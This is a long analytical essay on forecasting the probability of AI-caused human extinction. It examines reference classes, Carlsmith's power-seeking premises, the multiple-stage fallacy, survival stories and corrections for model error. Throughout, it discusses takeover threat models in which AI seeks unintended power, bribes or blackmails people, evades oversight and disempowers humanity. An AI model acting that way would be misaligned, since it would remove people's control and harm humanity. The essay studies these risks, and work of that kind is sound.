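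Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the selection problem. In their simplest model, correcting for it raises the upper limits by less than a factor of two. If human species typically lasted only 1,000 years, a few might still develop science, but they would have done so unusually quickly, and their scientists would find a short history behind them. Our history of 200,000 years is hard to reconcile with such a short typical lifespan. This reasoning fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a rigid timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago.

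They also checked their limits against extinction rates for other species, since people could still be around to observe those extinctions. Their highest fossil-based estimate for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.018% per century, which is close to Laplace's figure for humans.

Thomas's argument seems right, although he acknowledges that it depends on a disputed view about what people can learn from knowing who they are. For AI, it matters little whether he is right. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* defends a narrower form of the selection argument, which holds that past survival provides little evidence about new categories of catastrophe. That conclusion holds even if Thomas is right about selection, because a record of asteroids and volcanoes is mainly evidence about those hazards.

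### What happened to the large mammals

The concerned group compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more during roughly the last 129,000 years. Only 11, including elephants, rhinoceroses and the hippopotamus, survived to the year 1000, a loss of 81%. Researchers have argued about the cause for two centuries, but Svenning and colleagues find strong evidence that humans were responsible and little evidence that climate was. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) also found that the history of human settlement explained the geographical pattern of losses much better than climate did.

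As a prior for human extinction, 81% is about 2,400 times Laplace's 0.03%. But the 81% depends on picking the largest animals, since far fewer small mammals disappeared. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 351 extinctions among mammals of all sizes since the start of the Late Pleistocene, about 129,000 years ago. Roughly 6,000 mammal species are alive today, so between 5% and 6% have been lost.

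Humans share some traits with the animals that died out, such as slow reproduction, but they are also numerous and widespread and eat almost anything. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to reach people in a wide range of environments and defeat their ability to learn and respond. This is reassuring about threats such as volcanoes, but less so about an opponent that learns faster than people do. The other human species, such as the Neanderthals, might be a closer comparison. All of them are gone, and *Homo sapiens* probably drove some to extinction.

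Rosenberg and colleagues report that Blake, a skeptic in the 2023 collaboration, preferred a comparison with cockroaches and asked who would ever try to eradicate them from every inch of the Earth. Teshi, a concerned participant, used the comparison with other species mainly to argue that humans would lose control, since people now shape most of the planet's surface more than other mammals do. The record of other species supports her point better than it supports a forecast of extinction, because mice and cockroaches have done well but don't decide what happens to the places where they live.

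The 81% also doesn't cover a period comparable to a forecast for 2100. If the losses had been spread evenly over 50,000 years, the risk for each species would have been about 0.3% per century, only ten times Laplace's figure. If they had taken 1,000 years, it would have been about 15% per century. AI might act much faster than Stone Age hunters did, but the fossil record can't show that, so the claim needs a separate argument about AI.

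Losses also varied by region, with South America losing 62 species of mammals weighing 10 kilograms or more and Africa losing 18. One explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, while those in the Americas met human hunters suddenly. A sceptic who expects AI to improve gradually could find this encouraging, although the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. Sandom and colleagues also mention less comforting explanations, including the possibility that earlier hominins had already wiped out Africa's most vulnerable species.

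The 57 species are also close to a single test of what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, because the same intelligent species was responsible each time.

### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, but the skeptics considered extinction the extraordinary claim, while the concerned group thought it was survival. In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very large likelihood ratio. To move from Laplace's 0.03% to a 10% probability of extinction, someone needs evidence about 330 times more probable if extinction is coming than if it isn't.

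Someone who starts from the large mammals' 81% needs evidence about 38 times more probable if humanity will survive than if it won't to come down to 10%. Both are applying the maxim correctly. It determines how much evidence a person needs given their prior, but not which prior they should have, so neither side can use it to put the burden of proof on the other.

The obvious default starting points aren't neutral, so they don't settle where to begin. One is to treat all outcomes as equally likely. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, extinction gets a probability of 50%. If survival is divided into survival with human control and survival without it, the probability of extinction drops to a third, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

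Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a default that many people use in practice. He thinks that when someone first hears of a possible threat to human survival, it can be reasonable to assume something like a 10% chance that it will lead to existentially bad outcomes by default. He also notices that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. The default could help explain this pattern. If 10% is a good starting point, about nine in ten such threats should turn out to be harmless once properly understood. Astronomers can track asteroids and lower their estimate of that risk, but no one can do the same for superintelligence, so its estimate stays near 10%.

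Some of the worry about AI may therefore reflect how hard AI is to study. This doesn't justify assuming the danger is small, because nobody has done the analysis that would show that. But we can compare the 10% default with history. If people had good reason to fear 20 past technologies in this way, and each had a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all 20 would have been about 12%. At 1% each, it would have been 82%, so humanity's survival is nearly seven times as likely under the lower default. However, this comparison depends on which technologies we include in the 20, which is another reference class problem.

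"Burden of proof" can also refer to a rule for decisions. Courts presume innocence largely because convicting an innocent person is so bad, regardless of how many defendants are guilty. Similarly, a government could think catastrophe unlikely and still require AI developers to show that their systems are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A conservative revenue forecast assumes that half the expected traffic will come, while a conservative engineer designs for ten times as much. Some people who worry about AI think that machine-learning researchers confuse the two kinds of caution: they make modest forecasts, then treat those forecasts as a reason not to prepare for anything worse.

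Others think this misdescribes many researchers, who doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct data. Such researchers may never have considered extinction as a real possibility, and any probability they give in a survey may not be a stable credence. Telling them to prepare for unlikely disasters won't help much if they don't think the argument has established even a small probability.

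### Staying with past cases or leaving them

The best reason for staying with reference classes is the poor record of people who departed from them. Blake cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail disastrously at the start of 2000. The concerned group agreed that many people had predicted huge social changes from technologies that turned out to matter little. Stella, one of its members, also listed among the skeptics' best arguments that long chains of reasoning with vague concepts and no direct evidence form a reference class of their own, and that such arguments are often wrong.

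Skeptics also expected new technology to spread slowly. Ash argued that anything widely available by 2030 should already have a consumer market in 2023, and Blake argued that people stay attached to old tools for longer than forecasters expect. This made a large difference to the groups' forecasts for economic growth. FRI asked for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Annual growth of 3% or 4% has been normal for decades. The skeptics' median probability was 2%, and the concerned group's was 43%. The highest probability any skeptic gave was 11.2%, below the concerned group's lowest of 15%.

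The evidence about adoption is a good guide to how quickly firms and households will buy AI products, but it is less relevant to an AI system that acts without waiting for customers. Failed predictions are a reason to distrust dramatic forecasts, but calculating a base rate also requires counting the dramatic forecasts that came true. Skeptics conceded that major changes sometimes happen quickly. In the long-range research that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years on at least some types of question.

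The case against using reference classes is that none of them contains an AI catastrophe. A Go program's harmlessness is evidence about superintelligence only to the extent that the two are alike in the ways that matter, and people disagree about whether they are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. Relying on precedent can also lead people to dismiss new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change might have seemed extremely implausible a century ago.

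Wesley, a concerned participant, argued more modestly that different classes give different priors, which "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". A weighted average shows why. Suppose someone gives 99% of the weight to the survival record, at 0.03% per century, and 1% to the large mammals, at 15% per century if the losses took 1,000 years. The combined prior is about 0.18%, most of it from the mammals. To start as low as the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, that person would have to give the mammals no more than about 0.6% of the weight.

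This is a problem for anyone who is sure that AI belongs in the same class as volcanoes and asteroids. But the average doesn't support the concerned group's median of 20% either, because it reaches only 15% even with all the weight on the mammals. Anyone starting higher than that would need to argue that AI will act faster than human hunters did or is more dangerous in some other way.

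## Multiplying the steps of an argument

Anyone who starts well above 15% needs an argument that AI is more dangerous than the precedents, and such arguments usually have several steps. To get a probability from one, a forecaster estimates each step and multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The rule holds for any three claims, so nobody in the debate rejects it. People disagree about which steps belong in the calculation and about how well anyone can estimate the later terms, each of which is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened.

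### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It considers a catastrophe in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control to them. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

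| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
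| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. He follows Ord's broad definition of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone.

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He is less sure that it will be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, since developers may be able to train against any power-seeking they observe. The other premise is that the damage would spread until humanity lost control. Damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of that. He thinks the world might respond effectively at that point, though he is far from certain.

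He calls all these figures unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total. Greater confidence that capable AI is coming can't easily explain the change, because raising the probabilities of the first two premises to 100% would have brought the product to only 9.9%. He had probably also become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about catastrophes that don't require all six premises.

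### What must go wrong and what must go right

Participants in the 2023 collaboration noticed that the two groups were multiplying the probabilities of different events. Teshi, a concerned participant quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, named the two styles. In "default-success" reasoning, a forecaster lists the events that must happen for humanity to die out, multiplies their probabilities and gets a low probability of extinction. In "default-failure" reasoning, the forecaster lists what must happen for humanity to survive and gets a low probability of survival.

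Flint, a skeptic, described extinction as the end of a complex causal chain in which each step would need one of the worst possible outcomes. Three skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Wesley, on the concerned side, agreed that the future could go many ways but thought that "very few of them leave humans alive". Blake replied in effect that the concerned group found it much easier to imagine terrible futures than benign ones.

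Even with moderate probabilities, the estimate depends heavily on whether the argument multiplies the steps needed for catastrophe or the conditions needed for survival. If catastrophe needs six steps and each has an 80% chance, its probability is 0.8^6, or 26%. At 60% each, it is 4.7%. But if survival needs four conditions and each has a 70% chance, the probability of survival is 0.7^4, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of catastrophe.

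Nobody can consistently hold both the 4.7% and the 76%. Together they would put catastrophe at 4.7% and survival at 24%, leaving 71% for futures in which humanity neither survives nor fails to. Either some of the individual probabilities are wrong, or one of the lists does not contain what its author thinks it does. The meaning of a product depends on what the list claims:

| Claim about the list | What the product gives |
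|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs every item | The highest possible P(doom) |
| The items together would cause catastrophe | The lowest possible P(doom) |
| Survival needs every item | The highest possible chance of survival |
| The items together would secure survival | The lowest possible chance of survival |

A skeptic who multiplies many steps and gets a tiny P(doom) is claiming that catastrophe requires every step. Carlsmith claims only that his six premises together would bring catastrophe, so he treats the product of their probabilities as a lower bound. Catastrophe could also happen without all six, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident, or built one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which amounts to a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe in the 95% of futures where at least one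 premise fails.

Whether a step is necessary is often a debatable question of fact. Ash, a skeptic, doubted that AI could cause extinction without enormous advances in robotics. Quentin, who disagreed, thought an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do much of the damage through computer systems. If a forecaster gives those advances a 30% chance and then decides that AI doesn't need them, the final probability more than triples.

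### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Six stage probabilities that multiply to 2% average about 52%. Trump won the nomination the following year. One surprise can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, but Yudkowsky objected to the method of multiplying stage probabilities, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy.

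Eliezer Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters multiply absolute probabilities when they need conditional ones. Nate Silver, for example, was probably imagining the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, when he should have imagined what he would believe about Trump after seeing him get through all the earlier stages.

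A made-up case shows how much dependence between steps can matter. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, all of which depend on whether AI is hard to control. There is a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each step is 60% likely on its own, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 4.7%. The right answer is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, which is about 27%. Once one step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the next step has a 75% chance rather than 60%. The remaining four steps have chances of 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, if each step before them has happened.

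People who have learned to distrust overconfidence may resist giving any single step a probability as high as 80% or 90%. But anyone who refuses to use such figures can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention.

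Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% on each step will get about 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method. Carlsmith also got about 5% from a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent support for the estimate.

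Soares then tried both versions himself. With three premises, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six, his quick estimates multiplied to 69%. He had predicted a drop and thought both results were too low. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, which is small compared with the 72-point gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. The drop might have been larger for someone who wasn't watching for the effect.

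Most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith was about AI and society. In the three-premise version, Soares's total probability is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their different views on when capable AI will arrive account for a factor of 1.3, and their different views on how hard it will be to make safe account for a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of 4.75 comes from their different views on whether deployed systems that seek power would go on to disempower humanity.

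On that last question, Soares thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so there might be no smaller disaster to learn from. He also expected people to fail to act on any warning they got. Covid-19 had cost around $10 trillion, he argued, and governments still hadn't stopped risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but thought an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke bans and intense international coordination, given how strongly countries had reacted to much smaller nuclear accidents.

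When steps tend to succeed or fail together, the outcome that needs all of them becomes more likely, whether that outcome is extinction or survival. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the estimated chance of disaster. If the four survival conditions each have a 70% chance and are independent, the chance of disaster is 76%. But they might all depend on whether governments and companies turn out to be competent. If each condition has a 95% chance in a competent world and 45% in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the chance of disaster falls to 57%.

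The size of the correction depends on what connects the steps. Carlsmith suggested a very rapid rise in AI capabilities and general incompetence as possible common causes. But he saw little reason for the difficulty of making AI safe to depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he found was that if Yudkowsky's general outlook is right, Yudkowsky is probably right about several of these things at once.

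### Conjunctions that a story conceals

Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem, because a short argument can contain unstated claims. A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, although adding details can't make a story more probable. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument, or forecasting its conclusion directly, can hide how many things must be true.

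Carlsmith gave Soares the example of someone who wins the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, is struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster ought to break that story into parts. He thinks some detailed predictions about technology are similar, though less obviously so, and that the skill is in finding how many separate claims an argument really makes. He counts at least three in the argument about AI: it will arrive by 2070, making it safe is a real problem, and humanity will fail to solve that problem and die.

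Wesley's short case for worry was that people are trying to build something deadly that they don't know how to control. An argument that this will cause human extinction must also claim that they will succeed, that the system will have goals incompatible with human survival, and that nobody will stop it. Wesley may well have good reasons to believe all three, but a listener who finds the short version compelling hasn't yet considered them.

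Listing many routes to disaster can cause the opposite error. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* names this error in its title. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to disaster. At 2% each, the combined chance is 18%. Few people can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk, so a high total can result mostly from the length of the list.

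In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide events that kill all or almost all humans into five types, according to whether a state, another institution, an individual, an AI or nobody intends them. Humanity must avoid all five to survive, which they acknowledge is a tautology. If the chance of avoiding each is 90%, the total risk is 41%, and if it is 99.9%, the total risk is 0.5%. The list is useful for finding dangers, but it gives no reason to prefer either number.

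### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and ask what could prevent it. They find four main possibilities:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
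- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Kate Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that debates about risk usually begin by assuming that humanity will continue, and that this approach reverses the assumption. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it makes people who doubt the danger explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising stories about its destruction.

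The arithmetic here is closer to Carlsmith's, although the argument sounds like default-failure reasoning. Any one of the four safeguards is enough for survival, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. P(doom) is therefore the product of four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues work through several hypothetical outlooks. The four middle columns below give the chance that each safeguard works if those to its left have failed.

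| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by only a factor of nine on each safeguard, but the pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, and report a P(doom) of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75^4 is 0.316.

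Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a P(doom) below 5% is hard to defend. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful. To keep P(doom) under 5%, an optimist must then give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of success. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as a strong commitment, but 75% is not extreme, and someone who disagrees with their case against alignment could reasonably give it.

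The skeptics in the 2023 study could lower their estimates only slightly by doubting that powerful AI would arrive, because their median probability of it by 2100 was 90%. To reach their median P(doom) of 0.12%, a forecaster could assume three further safeguards, each with an 89% chance of working. None of those figures looks extreme, but each must be the chance that a safeguard works after the earlier ones have failed. If attempts to ban the research and to align the systems have both failed, developers are probably competitive and careless, and an 89% chance that oversight will still work seems too high. A skeptic could reply that AI that does most jobs better than people may still lack the power to destroy humanity by 2100.

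One safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a world in which safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. With no disaster to alarm them, governments don't ban further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Multiplying four separately estimated probabilities would miss this connection.

Their estimates also depend on their time frame, which is the next few thousand years. They doubt that oversight can last that long because small risks accumulate. A 0.1% annual risk, for example, becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years. Someone estimating the risk by 2070 or 2100 could accept this reasoning and still be much more optimistic about oversight. Their estimates also cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's or FRI's.

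### Reaching the same answer from both ends

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using the two approaches together. A list of ways to be destroyed will probably leave some out, which makes the estimate of P(doom) too low, while a list of ways to survive will probably also be incomplete, which makes the estimate too high. Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some hostile to human goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding "anything else" to the list doesn't help much, because people can't sensibly judge how likely something is if they haven't thought of it.

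Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to come, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend stays at home, the reason will probably be on the list. But people have a lot of experience with guests who don't come and no experience of living with superhuman AI, so there is less reason to expect the list of stories to be nearly complete.

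The bounds also depend on the estimates behind them. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that safe AI will be much harder to build than unsafe AI. If that probability should be 10%, his product falls to 1.3%. His 5% would then be too high, even though he left out other routes to catastrophe.

A coherent forecaster should reach the same P(doom) from either end, provided that the outcome and deadline are the same, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Soares therefore recommended comparing a list of what catastrophe needs with a list of what survival needs. He gave an example in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival has a 22.5% chance. (He said these were not his own numbers.)

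Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. If it had a 30% chance of surviving in the other 77.5% of cases, its total chance of survival would rise to about 46%. Including those other cases turns the list into a tree in which every branch ends in catastrophe or survival, so it no longer matters which of the two a forecaster started from. Sean Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tool, built at AI Safety Camp 2026, that arranges threats from AI as a tree. Users can enter their own probabilities and see how much P(doom) changes when they alter one.

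A tree makes a forecaster's assumptions visible, but it can't show whether people estimate better when they think about what must go wrong or about what must go right. FRI observed both approaches in 2023 but did not assign people to use them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning forecasters to one approach or the other and scoring their answers to questions that resolve within a year or two. Even a clear result might not carry over to questions about 2100.

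A simpler experiment would have the skeptics and the concerned group swap methods. The concerned group's median of 20% corresponds to figures that look moderate under either method: six steps to catastrophe at about 76% each, or four conditions for survival at about 95% each. The skeptics' 0.12% corresponds to six steps at about 33% each, which also looks moderate, but it requires four conditions for survival at about 99.97% each. A skeptic who readily gave such high figures would have a low P(doom) for reasons other than the choice of method. A skeptic who would go no higher than 99% for each condition would get a P(doom) of about 4%, more than 30 times the original number, and would have to decide which of the two answers to reject.

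## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% each depend on an argument that could be wrong. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument is wrong, for instance because it leaves out a step or uses a concept that doesn't fit the real world. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a method for including that chance in an estimate. The paper is about scientific reports that give a catastrophe a probability of something like one in a billion, but the method works for any probability.

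Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or not, the catastrophe can happen in two ways that don't overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The rule for multiplying steps turns each term into a product:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". A report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers must decide for themselves how far to trust the argument, P(A), and what they would believe without it, their fallback P(X|not A).

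In Ord and colleagues' example, a report that seems solid gives a probability of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The corrected probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

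The correction can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Suppose someone hears an argument that puts P(doom) at 90%, gives it a 50% chance of being sound, and would estimate 1% if it were unsound. Their estimate should be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 45.5%. Someone else has an argument for 0.01%, gives it a 10% chance of being flawed, and would estimate 5% if it were flawed. Their estimate should be 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, fifty times the argument's figure.

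Both results are weighted averages, so they must lie between the argument's number and the fallback. Doubting an argument should therefore make a person more worried if their fallback is higher than the argument's number, for example if the argument gives 90% and their fallback is 95%. The table shows how much the fallback matters in the two examples.

| Fallback | Argument for 90%, trusted at 50% | Argument for 0.01%, trusted at 90% |
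|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 45.0% | 0.012% |
| 1% | 45.5% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 55% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 70% | 5.0% |

The fallback changes the first estimate by a factor of about 1.6 and the second by about 400. People with very low estimates therefore need to defend their fallback as well as their argument, even if they trust the argument strongly.

The skeptics also need to be very sure that the opposing argument fails. A 2% chance that the argument for a 90% P(doom) is sound contributes 1.8 percentage points to the total, whatever probability they assign if it is unsound. To hold the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, a person can give that argument at most about one chance in 750 of being sound. Yampolskiy needs to be very sure that his own argument succeeds. Suppose his argument that nobody can control a superintelligence makes extinction certain if it is sound, and humanity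 has an even chance of surviving if it isn't. He can then hold his estimate of 99.9% only if he thinks there is at most a 0.2% chance that he has made a mistake.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations, any of which can be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time didn't include radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric.

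Retractions give a rough idea of how often published arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper received the same scrutiny as those in top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. Nobody has similar statistics for arguments about superintelligence, but it would be surprising if they failed less often, since most of them can't be tested by experiment.

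Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong can matter across the whole range of P(doom) estimates. Ord and colleagues say the correction matters little for moderately high probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%, but this holds only when the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. Someone who thinks an argument for 10% has a 50% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise estimate 1%, should lower their estimate to 5.5%.

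A correction for the chance that an argument is wrong shouldn't count the same doubt twice. When Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to the premise that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, the other 60% already covers the possibility that the case for that premise is wrong. A further correction should cover only what his premises leave out, such as the possibility that they describe the problem badly. This correction could raise or lower his estimate.

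Particle physics provides the clearest example of a risk estimate that is smaller than the chance of an error in the argument behind it. Before an American collider began operating, physicists calculated that the risk that it would produce "strange matter" that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. As Ord and colleagues point out, even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, more than a million times the stated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument left out the selection effect that also complicates humanity's survival record.

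When Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this, they got an even lower limit of one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so to get a probability of disaster we need to multiply the 0.3% by the chance of disaster given a mistake. Ord and colleagues consider that chance the hardest part to estimate.

Some stated probabilities are too small to take literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that his argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The corrected risk is 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than his figure, though still small enough that few people would worry about it.

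Independent arguments can make a very low estimate more credible. The case that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless had three parts. Physicists expected any black holes to evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

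A skeptic about AI catastrophe could try the same approach. If three independent arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is only one in a thousand. But the arguments may share an assumption, such as that AI won't become much more capable than people. If that assumption is wrong, all three could fail together.

Some critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, that a large enough imagined disaster would forbid almost any action, however improbable the disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny.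 Skeptics who think those probabilities are tiny won't be persuaded, but they can't rely on their estimate without first allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

### What to fall back on

If someone's argument fails, they still have their other arguments and the base rates they started from. People who disagree about which reference class to use will therefore also disagree about which estimate to fall back on. Someone who uses humanity's survival record might fall back on 0.03%, while someone who uses the extinction of large mammals might fall back on 15%.

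Starting from complete ignorance doesn't avoid the problem. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, treats the 6.25% of Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist, who gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance, as the estimate of someone who knows nothing. But some methods of overseeing AI depend on other AI that is already aligned, and these can't work once alignment has failed. If they make up half of the ways oversight could succeed, its chance of success falls to 25% and P(doom) rises to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI and so has also failed by that stage, and gets 10.4%. (He calls the first increase about 33%, but it is 50%. Mistakes in calculation occur in this literature too.)

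There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If Grossi's ignorant forecaster gives "anything else" a 50% chance of saving humanity, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the forecaster then learns that "anything else" consists of four separate possibilities and gives each a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. With the same professed ignorance, the forecaster has produced estimates from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending on how they divide up the possibilities.

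The four known safeguards give an upper limit on P(doom) for anyone who accepts the estimates for them, because additional ways to survive can only lower the probability that every safeguard fails. Grossi therefore goes too far when he concludes that P(doom) can't be given a number or even a range because nobody can sensibly give one to the unknown possibilities. But his examples do show that a 50% chance for each unknown isn't a neutral fallback.

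### Uncertainty about each step

People can accept an argument's structure and still be unsure of the numbers that go into it. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, studied this uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a winning entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. His headline estimate was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence.

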